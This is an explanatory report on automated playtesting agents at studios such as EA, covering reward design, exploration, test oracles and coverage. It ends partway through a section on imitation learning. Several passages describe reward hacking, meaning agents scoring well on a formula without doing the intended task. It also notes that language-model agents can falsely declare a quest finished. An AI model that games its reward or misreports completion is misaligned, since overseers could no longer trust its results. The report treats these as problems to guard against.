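# What automated playtesting agents in commercial game studios reveal about deploying learned agents

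## What playtesting agents do and how they are trained

A playtesting agent is a program that plays a video game to test it. It walks around, fights, solves puzzles or talks to characters much as a player would. The test harness, which is the code around the agent, starts the game, sends it the agent's actions, and records and scores the results. Game studios have used such programs for years, mostly as scripted bots, whose behaviour a programmer writes as rules or objectives. Since about 2018 some studios have added learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training, and since 2025 a few have tried agents built on general language models.

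Studios want automation because modern games are too big to test by hand. In *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023), Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) count 601 features to test in the shooter *Battlefield V*. They estimate the manual work at about half a million hours, or some 300 years for one person. Many problems still reach players across the industry. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) cites a study in which 80% of 50 popular games had needed urgent updates.

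### What studios test for

Some faults are easy to recognize, such as a crash, a character falling through the floor, or a character getting stuck between two rocks. Other faults leave the game running but give a player an unfair advantage. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) call these game exploits in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their examples are walking through a wall and hiding inside an object, both possible when an object lacks its collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes it solid. In role-playing games, testers also have to check whether a player can finish a quest. Maniar and Banatt (2026) point out in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* that a quest can be logically correct and still impossible because something the player needs is behind an impassable wall.

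A game can have problems with difficulty or balance even when nothing is broken. To find them, a studio wants to know how many attempts an ordinary player will need to finish a puzzle level, or whether one weapon beats all the others. An agent that plays flawlessly is a poor measure of difficulty because it never makes the mistakes that beginners make.

So the agent's design depends on the aim of the test. Luo, Li and colleagues observe in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that an agent that plays for the highest score may settle on a single safe route and never try an optional mechanic. Testers looking for faults therefore care about coverage, the share of a game's reachable places or states that testing has visited. But an agent that only wanders may cover the opening area thoroughly and never reach the later content.

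### Why scripted bots fall short

Scripted bots behave predictably, so a tester can repeat a run and compare the results. This suits them to regression tests, which studios run on every new version of a game to see whether something that worked has broken. AutoPlayers, an in-house system at Electronic Arts (EA), takes objectives such as "move" or "defend" and uses fixed rules to carry them out. Upkeep takes the most work. According to EA's *SEED Applies Machine Learning Research*, someone has to build a new test each time a change to a feature breaks an existing one.

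The bots' other weakness is how they navigate. Most follow a navigation mesh, a precomputed map of walkable surfaces. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, describe it as a collection of flat convex polygons. A character can walk anywhere within a polygon without hitting obstacles such as trees or rocks. Neighbouring polygons are linked in a graph, and a standard search algorithm finds a path through it.

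Suppose a level designer forgets to make one stretch of wall solid. The navigation mesh still stops at the wall, because the walkable ground was supposed to end there. A scripted bot with a target on the far side follows the route it is given through the door, and the test passes every time. A human player, who steers freely and bumps into things, may go through the wall in the first minute. The bot also misses cracks where players get stuck, because these tend to be in places where nobody expected a player to go, and Bergdahl and colleagues note that navigation meshes very rarely cover such places. In their missing-wall experiment, the scripted bot kept to its route while the learned agent went through the gap.

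### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error, making actions that lead to more reward more likely. A formula called the reward function scores the agent's behaviour. Training changes the policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In a shooter, the agent might observe its character's position and speed, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in a dozen directions. Its actions can be the same stick movements and jumps that a player makes, without relying on a navigation mesh.

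A reward for exploring shows how this works. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded their agents for reaching places with few earlier visits:

$$R = 0.5 \times \left(1 - \frac{N}{500}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of visits to that place. The agent receives a reward of about 0.5 for visiting a new place, 0.25 for one with 250 visits, and nothing after 500 visits.

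Suppose an agent reaches a fork. On the left is a corridor with 450 visits, which gives a reward of 0.05, and on the right is an unvisited ledge, which gives about 0.5. If the untrained policy picks each side half the time, its average reward is 0.275. Going right gives 0.225 more than that average, and going left gives 0.225 less. The update therefore shifts the numbers inside the network slightly, so that the agent goes right perhaps 55% of the time instead of 50%. After many rounds, it nearly always goes right. By then the ledge has had hundreds of visits and gives little reward, and whatever lies beyond it gives more.

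The agent also counts later rewards, but at a discount. Gordillo and colleagues used a factor of 0.98 per step, so a reward of 0.5 that is fifty steps away is worth about 0.18 now. Because later rewards count, an agent can learn to make a jump that earns nothing immediately but leads to a new platform.

Two algorithms for updating the policy appear repeatedly in the EA cases. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns only from experience the current policy has just collected and discards it after each update. It keeps training steady by limiting how much each update can change the policy. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy, so it needs far fewer game steps, but its training is less stable and sometimes has to start over. Gillberg and colleagues tried both and preferred PPO for its steadier results. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*,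 Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) chose SAC for a football game from which they could collect only about 120 samples a second.

A game keeps changing while the studio builds it, so a policy that worked on last month's version may fail on this month's. Training the old network a little further takes less computation than starting again, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns something new. Sestini and colleagues warn that this risk grows with each round of further training.

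Exploring a map may not require learning. Lu and colleagues used a method that saves a checkpoint at every new place, returns to a promising one, and takes random actions from there. It reached far more places than an RL agent with a novelty reward, and it covered a map 1.5 kilometres on a side within ten hours on one machine. But on EA's map, an agent taking random actions failed at the harder climbs and chained jumps, even though Gordillo and colleagues also let it restart from places it had already reached. The games and maps differ too much to settle whether learning is needed. A studio that can save and restore its game at will might reasonably try the random method first, because it is simpler to build.

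### Learning from players, and not learning at all

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy recorded players or experts. The studio records each situation and the action the person took, and the network learns to choose the same action in similar situations. A game team can do this without knowing how to write a reward function, and training can be quick. In one EA comparison, it took 20 minutes, while RL took five hours. Imitation learning also suits measuring difficulty, where the agent should play like a person.

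The weakness of imitation learning is that it depends on recorded demonstrations. Gillberg and colleagues first tried it for the helicopters in *Battlefield 2042* when the helicopters were still so hard to fly that good demonstrations were difficult to record. Any later change to the game would have made those recordings obsolete. An agent that stays close to what people have already done is also an unreliable way to find out what happens when a player tries something new.

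An agent built on a general language model can work without training on the game. Developers connect the model to the game through tools that list nearby objects, walk the character to a place or pick a line of dialogue. The model receives a goal in ordinary words, calls a tool, receives the result as text and chooses the next call. Buddy, the agent that Maniar and Banatt built at Riot Games, works this way. If a game offers no such access, the model has to rely on the screen. Lap, for instance, converts screenshots of a match-three puzzle into a structured representation of the board before a language model selects the move.

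Such an agent can test a new quest when given a new instruction, without another training run. It struggles with fast action, and Maniar and Banatt concede that an agent with a specially trained controller is better suited to testing combat that depends on timing and reactions.

### From Walk Monster to language models

Walk Monster, an early and well-known tool of this kind, did no learning. The programmer Casey Muratori built it during work on the puzzle game *The Witness* (2016). It checked where the player's character could walk and exposed spots where a player could get stuck. In *Killing the Walk Monster*, Muratori (2018) dates the first article about the tool to 2012. Gordillo and colleagues call its results impressive for such simple rules, but add that movement in *The Witness* is in practice two-dimensional.

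Learned agents followed around 2018, when a team at King, the maker of *Candy Crush Saga*, trained a network on players' moves in order to evaluate puzzle levels. In 2019 Wuji combined RL with evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best of a population of agents, and tested two commercial combat games. EA's research group, SEED, then tried RL agents on purpose-built maps, and by 2023 EA had connected learned agents to AutoPlayers for *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*. TITAN applied language models to testing commercial online role-playing games in 2025, and Riot's Buddy appeared in November 2026. Studios have mostly used the newer methods alongside the older ones. In EA's two games, learned agents took over some difficult navigation and scripted bots kept doing the rest.

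### A flaw in the game or a flaw in the test

Learned agents often surprise the people who train them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of this from across machine learning. In game testing, a surprise can mean that the agent has found a flaw in the game, which is what the tester wants. It can also mean reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the reward or check without doing what its designer wanted. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot whose reward rises as visible clutter falls, so it might hide things in the wrong cabinets.

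The two are easy to confuse. Suppose that in one quest the player must carry a parcel over a guarded bridge to a lighthouse keeper. A tester trains an RL agent on the quest and gives it 10 points whenever the parcel comes within two metres of the keeper. After a night of training, the agent no longer uses the bridge. It throws the parcel at a fence by the river, and the parcel passes through the fence and slides to the keeper's feet, which earns the agent its 10 points.

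If the game now counts the parcel as delivered, any player can skip the guards, and the studio has an exploit to fix before release. If the game counts a delivery only when the character hands the parcel over, the quest is unfinished, a player would gain nothing by the throw, and the 10 points reflect a badly chosen formula. The studio is then worse off than if it had run no test, because the quest is recorded as having passed even though nobody has checked the bridge. The recording of the throw looks the same in both cases, so the tester has to check whether the game's own rules marked the quest as complete.

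Even then, one recording can show both a real bug and an unearned score, because a fence that lets parcels through is worth fixing whether or not the throw gains a player anything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate problems, and suggests testing for a simulator bug by checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour. Both are nuisances in robotics, where the simulator only stands in for the world, but in a game studio the simulator is the product, so a bug in it is a useful finding.

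The book's advice to log actual task performance separately from the training reward, as a guard against reward hacking, applies directly to playtesting agents. Language-model agents need the same precaution because they can declare a quest finished when it is not. Buddy's bug-finding trials therefore use the game engine's own record to determine completion.

### The test oracle problem

If the parcel does count as delivered, someone or something still has to determine whether the designers intended that, because many games reward clever shortcuts. The source of that judgment is called the test oracle, and it can be a rule, a crash log, a model or a person. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) gives the standard view from software engineering, in which a test case needs an input and a precise description of the correct output. Playtesting agents produce enormous numbers of inputs,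 but the description of the correct output is often missing, which is known as the test oracle problem.

The log is enough to detect a crash, and simple rules catch some other faults. *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* (2022) gives the example of checking the character's height at every step, which can reveal a fall through the terrain. This check is much harder to write when the playable area moves or has an irregular shape.

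Lu and colleagues used the navigation mesh as an oracle. They compared every position their agents reached with the mesh and marked those more than three metres away as likely signs of a bug. On a small map with two planted bugs (defects added on purpose to measure whether testers find them), their method consistently found both. One of them let agents get on top of a boundary wall and then fall off the map. A marked position is not necessarily a bug, though, since a rooftop that players are meant to reach by jumping could lie just as far from the mesh. Similarly, when Gordillo and colleagues looked for spots where agents got stuck, one region that trapped agents was there by design.

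In *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds*, Kato, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) observe that what counts as correct behavior in an open-world game changes with updates and balance changes, and that the same inputs can produce different results because of physics and chance. They propose that developers set limits on how often a failure may occur, weighted by its impact, instead of relying on a single run.

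Studios can also train a model to act as the oracle, though its usefulness depends on its error rates. Luo and colleagues cite a classifier that recognised texture glitches with 86.8% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 6.7%. At that rate, it would raise about 670 false alarms on 10,000 clean screenshots. They also report a test on 41 hours of industrial game footage, in which a vision-language model with a single prompt reached an average precision of 0.50, meaning roughly half of what it flagged was fine.

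Bergdahl and colleagues consider it an advantage that an RL agent has no prior understanding of how people are supposed to play the game, because this leads it to try the wall. It also means that the agent's success cannot establish whether the gap in the wall is a mistake. In EA's early experiments, people judged this by looking at maps of where the agents had been.

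## Electronic Arts' test maps: finding missing walls and ways out of the level

The missing-wall experiment comes from the first of two studies by SEED, EA's research group, on how learned agents could test a map. In slides from 2020, Bergdahl and colleagues estimated that trying every map and mode of *Battlefield V* for one hour each would take 288 people a full working day. For the experiments, however, they built four small maps, each representing a small part of a larger level, and gave the agents navigation goals.

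### A wall without collision

The agent received 27 numbers at each step. Of these, 15 described the character, including its velocity, its position relative to the goal and whether it was touching the ground. The other 12 came from rays cast in various directions to sense obstacles. The agent had no picture of the level and no navigation mesh. All agents started from the same positions, so any spread across the map came from their own movement.

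Each step towards the goal added a small amount to the agent's reward, and an equal step away subtracted the same amount. Without discounting, the rewards over a route would add up to the distance gained, so walking around through a door would score the same as walking straight through the wall. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, which lowers the score of the detour. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away behind the wall, and the route through the door first takes the agent 10 metres further from the goal and then 20 metres towards it. At one metre and one point per step, with SEED's discount factor of 0.98, the straight walk is worth about 9.1 points and the detour about 4.4. Once a few agents have walked through the wall by chance, training favours that route.

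Bergdahl and colleagues tracked this with heat maps. The scripted bot kept following the route from its navigation mesh. After 5 million steps, the learning agents had spread fairly evenly over the map, and by the end of training they took a nearly optimal path through the wall. The early wandering helps testers by covering the map, and the later path shows them the exploit.

Still, the comparison is better evidence that the scripted bot was weak than that learning helps. The study did not include a bot that just wandered, which might also have walked through the wall on so small a map.

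A similar map contained five areas that trapped any character who entered them. The team plotted each agent's position when its time ran out. The positions clustered in all five traps, and the researchers could spot the clusters by eye.

Training took between 50 million and 1,000 million frames, depending on the map. Four machines ran the game and a fifth trained the policy, at about 10,000 interactions per second. Each chosen action lasted three frames, which makes 30,000 actions per second. Bergdahl and colleagues equated this with 3,000 human players, assuming that a person performs ten actions per second. The comparison covers only the volume of input, because a person needs fewer frames than the agent to learn a map's layout.

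They also proposed training time as a measure of difficulty. Agents needed 88 million frames to reach 80% of the maximum reward on the missing-wall map, 299 million on a map with climbing and jumps, and 342 million when that map's platforms moved. The order is plausible, but they did not check it against how hard people found the maps.

### Rewarding agents for going somewhere new

Lu and colleagues criticise this first study because a reward for approaching goals gives an agent little reason to visit the rest of the map. In 2021 Gordillo and colleagues dropped the goals and rewarded agents only for novelty. Their map was 500 metres on a side and 50 metres high, with chained jumps, climbable walls and elevators. They ran 320 agents across several machines and used the agents' combined experience to train one shared policy.

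A character almost never returns to exactly the same coordinates, so to count visits the researchers had to define what counted as the same place. The training server kept a list of points. When an agent was more than 5 metres from every point on the list, its position became a new point with a counter of 1. Otherwise, the nearest point's counter went up by 1. This counter was the $N$ in the earlier formula, so the reward fell from about 0.5 for a new point to zero on the 500th visit to that point.

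The counter rose with every observation, so an agent that stood still also used up the reward. Each point could give a total reward of about 125. The researchers chose the 5-metre spacing by trial, because closer points would have meant a longer list to search and wider spacing would have made rewards too rare to learn from.

Each episode lasted 3,000 steps, or one minute of play, after which the agent respawned. The first episodes began near the middle of the map at ground level. Later, the server drew starting points from the list, favouring those with few visits. For example, an agent was fifty times as likely to restart at a point with 10 visits as at one with 500. The server used only points where an agent had already stood on something, so no agent started in mid-air or in a sealed room.

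Designers could draw an exploration boundary around the area under test and mark regions of interest inside it. An episode ended when the agent left the boundary. Because saving every path of 320 agents would have taken too much storage, the system saved a path only if it crossed the boundary or the edge of a region at a clearly different spot from the paths already saved. When the boundary was drawn along the outer walls, every saved path was a separate way out of the level.

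The agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. That percentage is based on an estimate that about 25,000 points were reachable. Adding a first-person camera image to the agents' 37 numerical inputs improved coverage.

In their talk *Towards Advanced Automated Game Testing with AI*, Gisslén and Tollmar (2021) called the final model "maybe even useless" and the collected data the valuable part. The trained policy had little further use because the reward has nearly vanished everywhere by the end of training. They also listed integration into a game's development pipeline as future work, which EA later took up for *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*.

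### Planted bugs and unplanted ones

Gordillo and colleagues had removed the collision from one segment of the outer wall, and a saved path led out through it. They had also planted surfaces that froze any character on contact. To find these, the server counted the episodes that ended at each point and flagged the outliers, which included every trap. These results confirm that the recording and the displays work. They are weaker evidence that the system can find unknown faults, because the researchers knew what kinds of fault to look for.

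Three other faults were their own mistakes:

- Agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky and out of the level. The team closed the gap.
- Agents climbed a badly sloped corner to a platform that players should have reached only by elevator. After the team corrected the slope, the elevator was the only way up.
- Agents fell between two platforms and could not get out.

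The elevator fault showed up in a graph that the server built by linking the points agents moved between. A designer could pick a start and a destination and see a route assembled from the agents' movements, and in this case the route went up the wall. An area that was supposed to be unreachable also turned out to have one entrance, though Gordillo and colleagues do not mention whether they had put it there on purpose.

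The unplanted faults are the better evidence that the method can help a designer. The study does not show how many of them a human tester would have found in the same 24 hours, and it used a research map that professional testers had not already searched.

### Random actions and pixels

Lu and colleagues used Go-Explore, the checkpoint method that covered a map 1.5 kilometres on a side in ten hours on one machine. They tested it on three proprietary maps built in Unreal Engine 5, with 16 agents sharing one record of the places they found. The planted bugs included the boundary wall that agents could climb and a misplaced volume that let them walk into a solid block.

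The agents on Microsoft's maps took random actions for only 128 steps before restarting from a promising checkpoint. The random agents in EA's comparison had 3,000 steps, long enough to fall off a ledge and spend most of a minute wandering below it. This difference may partly explain why random actions did so well on Microsoft's maps and so badly on EA's.

The choice of checkpoint also mattered. Restarting near unvisited parts of the navigation mesh covered the mesh fastest on the large map, but restarting at rarely visited places found far more distinct positions, so it is probably better for a tester looking for ways off the mesh. Lu and colleagues also gave a curiosity-trained agent the same kind of restarts. It was quicker than the random agent at first but then fell behind, perhaps because it kept returning to areas that had rewarded it earlier.

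Both approaches need access to the game's internals, at least to read the character's position. *Inspector* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose only input is the screen image, so that it could test games whose source code the tester does not have. Counting visits does not work with images, because hardly any two screenshots are identical. The agent instead uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screenshot into a list of numbers. The second trains on the screenshots seen so far to predict those numbers. Its error is larger for new views than for familiar ones, and the agent receives that error as its reward.

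Inspector covered more of the map than a human tester in two sample Unreal Engine games, a shooter and an action role-playing game. It also looks for important objects such as health packs and walks around them, imitating 25 recordings of testers doing so. While exploring, it encountered two apparent bugs that nobody had planted. In one, the character stood in a corner with nothing under its feet, and in the other it sank into a rock. But Inspector has no component that recognizes bugs, and Liu and colleagues leave that for future work.

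Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) report in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* that cooperating curious agents covered more of a 3D game in less time than a single agent did.

### Starting from a demonstration

An agent that explores everywhere spends much of its time in places the designer does not care about, and leaves a pile of data in which somebody must find the faults. A later SEED method addresses both problems by starting from a person's route. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, short for curiosity-conditioned proximal trajectories, recorded six demonstrations of the intended way to each of four hard-to-reach areas. The agent's reward then combined three parts:

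$$R = \alpha\, r_{c} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{i} + r_{e}$$

Here $r_c$ rewards novelty, $r_i$ rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, and $r_e$ rewards being in the target area. The weight $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, redrawn for each episode and given to the agent. The agent follows the demonstrated route closely when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and looks for a different route to the same place when it is 0.9.

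After training, the system keeps the episodes with $\alpha$ of at least 0.5 that reached the target. It flags those whose average novelty is above a threshold, meaning that the agent arrived by a route the demonstrators had not taken. Sestini and colleagues inserted bugs into a map of the same size as Gordillo's and compared four versions of the reward:

| Reward | States covered (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs flagged |
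|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT, with $\alpha$ varying by episode | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed equal mix of novelty and imitation | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

One flagged route went through a missing piece of wall. In another, the agent had learned to get over a wall by using a glitch that allowed endless jumps.

The method needs a separate training run for each area, and Sestini and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss bugs far from the demonstrated routes. Lu and colleagues add that, like other imitation methods, it may fail after large changes to the map.

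### Does it help not to know the designer's intention?

The CCPT results are relevant to the claim by Bergdahl and colleagues that an agent benefits from not knowing how people are supposed to play. Research on human players gives the claim some support. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) reports an experiment in which 30 people played a very simple game with a princess and rewards hidden in the open space. The players immediately assumed that the princess was the goal and did not explore the space where the rewards were. Professional testers would presumably look harder, since searching odd corners is their job, but they also have habits.

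In Sestini's comparison, the agents trained on novelty alone had the least information about the designer's intended route, and they found ten bugs. Agents trained to imitate that route and also rewarded for leaving it found thirteen while covering less of the map. Agents trained on imitation alone found one. So training on the intended route didn't reduce the number of bugs found, as long as the reward also pushed the agent away from that route.

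In an experiment at Tencent, described in *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing*, Celemin (2025) placed a "ghost wall" in a level. The wall was visible and present in the navigation mesh but did not stop anyone. The agent had already learned to navigate and normally avoided obstacles. One version followed its learned policy exactly, while another mixed in random actions wherever the map was still poorly explored. The second version went through the ghost wall many more times. It could discover the fault despite having information about the wall, because its random actions made it bump into things that a competent navigator avoids.

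Celemin also found that bugs in the level under test can disrupt an agent's training there. A bug can make the character's position jump or its observations contradict each other. These faults affect a trained agent only while they last, but during training they can spoil the whole policy. Celemin therefore trains the agent's movement in a clean environment and uses a separate search procedure to choose where it should go.

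The case for using an agent that doesn't know how players are meant to behave is strongest for faults like the missing wall, which testers find by trying things that look pointless. That ignorance doesn't help them judge whether what the agent found is a fault. In CCPT, the demonstrations helped with that judgment because they recorded what the designer meant players to do.

### What coverage cannot show

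In Sestini's comparison, the agents with the highest coverage did not find the most bugs. One reason is that a position counter records where an agent went but not what it did there, so walking past a chest and opening it count as the same visit. In *CA2*, a project by McGill University and the publisher Ubisoft, Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues (2026) make the same point about program code: one game state can trigger different functions depending on the player's action. They gave agents the list of functions currently running and a target function to trigger. In a small robot game, this raised the share of functions that the best agents triggered from 72% to 79%.

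An empty patch on a coverage map is also ambiguous, because the area may be unreachable or the agents may not have been skilled enough to reach it. If 320 agents fail to enter a forbidden room, the designer has some evidence, but not proof, that players can't enter it either.

Lu and colleagues compare the agents' positions with the navigation mesh, so errors in the mesh affect their results. Designers keep moving terrain and objects, and the mesh is not always updated to match. Raghavan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Navmesh using Geometry*, check the mesh at Ubisoft without sending a character through the level. Their program divides the terrain and collision shapes into small cubes, works out which ones a character could walk on, and compares the result with the mesh. Checking a region takes between one and seven minutes. However, the check does not cover climbing, and it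 assumes the collision shapes are correct. If a wall has no collision shape and the engine built the mesh from the same faulty data, the program's result will match the mesh and it will miss the error.

High coverage is also the wrong aim for finding some exploits. In a hockey game, for example, a player may be able to take an almost unbeatable shot from an ordinary position. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) searches EA's *NHL 26* for high-scoring tactics instead of unvisited states.

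Even when an agent reaches a fault, someone has to notice it. Luo and colleagues note that the exploring agent and the test oracle need not be trained together, so a studio could add a general vision-language model to judge the screenshots. Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) tried this at Sony with six models in *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA*. An exploring agent collected images of a level where some solid objects had lost their collision, so the character could sink into them. With a general prompt, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, caught 82% of the faulty images, but about a third of the images it flagged were clean.

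Those error rates came from a test set with equal numbers of faulty and clean images. The agent's collection, even after the researchers had thinned it out, held 516 faulty images and 2,420 clean ones. At the same error rates, the model would flag about 420 faulty images and 940 clean ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Many of the misclassified images showed the character merely standing close to a wall. Celemin and colleagues recommend such models only as a first filter, with a person or a second program checking whatever they flag.

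## Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space: adding a learned agent to a production test system

EA's experiments on purpose-built maps did not show whether a learned agent could work inside a commercial game while its developers were still changing it. Gillberg and colleagues tried this in the multiplayer shooter *Battlefield 2042* and the horror game *Dead Space* (2023).

EA added a learned agent because the testing workload was rising with each *Battlefield* game and its scripted bots were close to the limit of what they could cover. For *Battlefield V*, the workload was already about half a million hours by hand.

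### AutoPlayers and the decision to replace only the flying

Those scripted bots run on AutoPlayers. *AI for Testing* (Gillberg, 2019) describes its uses in *Battlefield V*, from specific scripted test cases to soak tests, which are long runs that show whether a full 64-player match stays stable. EA later used the bots in *Star Wars: Battlefront 2*, *Apex Legends*, *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*, according to *AI for Testing at EA*, GDC's summary of a later conference talk.

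A tester gives a bot objectives, either in code or in a visual editor. One script makes bots defend a capture point chosen at random and move to another after a random interval. Settings on each objective determine whether the bot attacks enemies, stays passive or is invincible. Fixed rules control how the bot fights, using measures such as the distance to the enemy and the weapon's effective range, so the tester does not have to specify this.

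To move a bot, AutoPlayers gets a path from the game's navigation system as a list of waypoints. The locomotion code then computes the controls that take the bot from one waypoint to the next. Walking, driving a tank and flying a helicopter each use a different version of this code.

The helicopter version was the hard one because even expert players found the helicopters very difficult to steer in pre-production, and the developers kept changing the flight settings. Nobody had time to rewrite the control code properly after each change. *Dead Space* had a similar problem in its zero-gravity sections, where the player can move and turn in every direction and inertia keeps the character drifting.

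EA used a learned policy for only these two kinds of movement. The policy takes over the movement controls when a bot gets into the pilot's seat or enters a zero-gravity section, and the ordinary locomotion code resumes once the bot is back on foot. Scripts still choose the destination and everything else the bot does, so testers could keep their existing tests, and a badly trained policy could disrupt only the movement it controls.

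This gave the helicopter agent a narrower job than the agents on EA's test maps, which found missing walls by wandering. It could help show whether a helicopter can reach every intended place without getting stuck, but it was less likely to find a hole in the map where nobody had thought to send it.

### From a Unity prototype to the full game

Early in development the real game was too unstable for training, so the team first built a prototype in Unity, a commercial game engine. The prototype helicopter had the same controls as the real one, but its thrust, torque and turning radius differed. The team used the prototype to try out observations, rewards and network designs quickly. The resulting setup needed very little tuning when they moved it to EA's own engine, Frostbite, and they reused it for *Dead Space*.

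The next stage was a test range inside the real game. For *Battlefield 2042*, this was a flat level with the real helicopter but no textures or objects to hit, so that many more agents could run in it at higher speed. For *Dead Space*, it was a zero-gravity space larger than any in the finished game, where the agent flew to random waypoints. Removing the scenery was possible only because the agents received numbers, not images. An agent trained on images of a bare level would have received very different input in the finished one.

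To run the agent in the full game, the team exported the trained network to a file and packed it with the game's data, because a copy of the game could not always connect to the training server. The game collected the agent's observations with the same code as in training, which ruled out one common source of mismatch between training and deployment.

The training level was also flat and empty, unlike real maps, so the policy had no experience of buildings. Its observations included the height above the ground but nothing about obstacles ahead. On a real map, it therefore relied on AutoPlayers to place waypoints with a clear straight line between them. Gillberg and colleagues do not report how often helicopters hit something on real maps.

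### What the agent observed and controlled

At each step the helicopter agent received 24 numbers. They covered:

- the positions of the current and next waypoints relative to the helicopter, and the distance to the current one
- the distance from the straight line between the previous waypoint and the current one
- the height above the ground
- velocity and acceleration
- the helicopter's rotation, and how that had changed since the last step
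- how directly the nose pointed at the waypoint

The network received three successive observations at once. In *Dead Space* the agent had the same observations except for the height.

The policy output five numbers between −1 and 1. Four set the throttle, the pitch (nose up or down), the yaw (turning left or right) and the roll (tilting sideways). The fifth fired the weapon when it reached 0.5. In *Dead Space*, forward and sideways movement replaced the throttle and the weapon. Because the controls were continuous, the agent could make the small corrections it needed for landing.

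Each training flight in *Battlefield 2042* began with the helicopter on the ground. The agent had to take off, fly through a series of waypoints and land at the last one. In *Dead Space*, the agent trained in zero gravity and only had to travel between random waypoints.

### The helicopter's reward

The two games used largely the same reward at each step:

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{d} + \beta\phi + \gamma\delta + \psi\,\mathbb{1}(\text{arrived})$$

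Here $d$ is the helicopter's distance from the straight line between waypoints, so the first term grows as that distance shrinks. The value $\phi$ measures how directly the nose points at the waypoint, from 1 (straight at it) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (directly away). The value $\delta$ is how much closer the helicopter has come to the waypoint since the last step, and it is negative when the helicopter has moved away. The last term is a bonus for coming within a set distance of the waypoint, where $\mathbb{1}(\text{arrived})$ equals 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise.

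Developers can adjust the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\psi$, which set how much each part counts. Gillberg and colleagues do not publish the values they used, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a helicopter is 4 metres from the line, its nose is 30 degrees off target, and it has just come 1.2 metres closer to a waypoint that is still far away.

| Term | Invented weight | Measurement | Points |
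|---|---|---|---|
| Staying near the line | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $d = 4$ | 0.05 |
| Facing the waypoint | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\phi = 0.87$ | 0.09 |
| Getting closer | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\delta = 1.2$ | 0.60 |
| Arriving | $\psi = 10$ | not yet | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.74 |

If the helicopter flew the opposite way at the same speed, with its tail towards the waypoint, it would score about −0.64.

The formula also shows how easily a sensible reward can favour the wrong behaviour. With these weights, a helicopter hovering 10 centimetres from the line would earn 2 points per step from the first term alone, so five steps of hovering would be worth as much as the bonus for arriving. Gillberg and colleagues do not report that any helicopter did this, and better weights or a cap on the first term would remove the incentive to hover. But a developer who watched only the total score could miss the hovering.

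*Battlefield 2042* needed one more term because gravity acts on its helicopters and collisions destroy them. The agent received a penalty whenever the helicopter was on its side or upside down. The system measured tilt by taking the dot product of two arrows of length 1, one pointing out of the helicopter's roof and the other straight up. The result is 1 in level flight, 0.5 at a tilt of 60 degrees, 0 at 90 degrees and −1 upside down. The penalty applied at 0 or below, so the agent could still bank steeply in a turn. If the penalty were 1 point, an invented figure, the step in the table would score −0.26 with the helicopter on its side. Gillberg and colleagues found that bad orientation did the most harm during landing, when the helicopter was likely to crash.

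### Many helicopters, few astronauts

*Battlefield 2042* is a multiplayer game, so one copy of it can hold many agents. EA ran 250 of them at once on five game servers. *Dead Space* is a single-player game, and without extra engineering the team could run only 7 agents at once. At the same game speed, the helicopter agents in *Battlefield 2042* collected experience about 36 times as fast as the agents in *Dead Space*.

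Data was scarce in *Dead Space*, which favoured SAC, but the team chose PPO because its results were steadier. They argue that, in general, a studio should prefer a slow algorithm that reliably produces a working agent to a fast one that needs several attempts for each version of the game.

The finished policy also had to be fast. EA's existing test automation needed less than 100 microseconds per decision, and Gillberg and colleagues treated that as the upper limit. At 100 microseconds each, decisions for 64 bots would take one processor core 6.4 milliseconds, and a game running at 60 frames per second has only 16.7 milliseconds for everything in a frame. The networks were therefore small, with between a thousand and a million parameters. The limit also ruled out observations that were slow to collect, since the game has to collect them again for every decision.

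### What went wrong

Gillberg and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to keep up with the production code and train agents in it directly, because the game was changing too fast. They recommend copying the most stable version of the game and accepting no updates until training has succeeded on that copy. This gives the agent a steady environment, but its policy is out of date by the time it joins the current version. They also advise testing the training setup continuously, because a change to the game can break the setup as well as the policy.

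Imitation learning had the same problem, because its recordings would have gone out of date as the game changed. The team tried generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from recorded human behaviour, and the agent is rewarded when that network classifies its behaviour as human.

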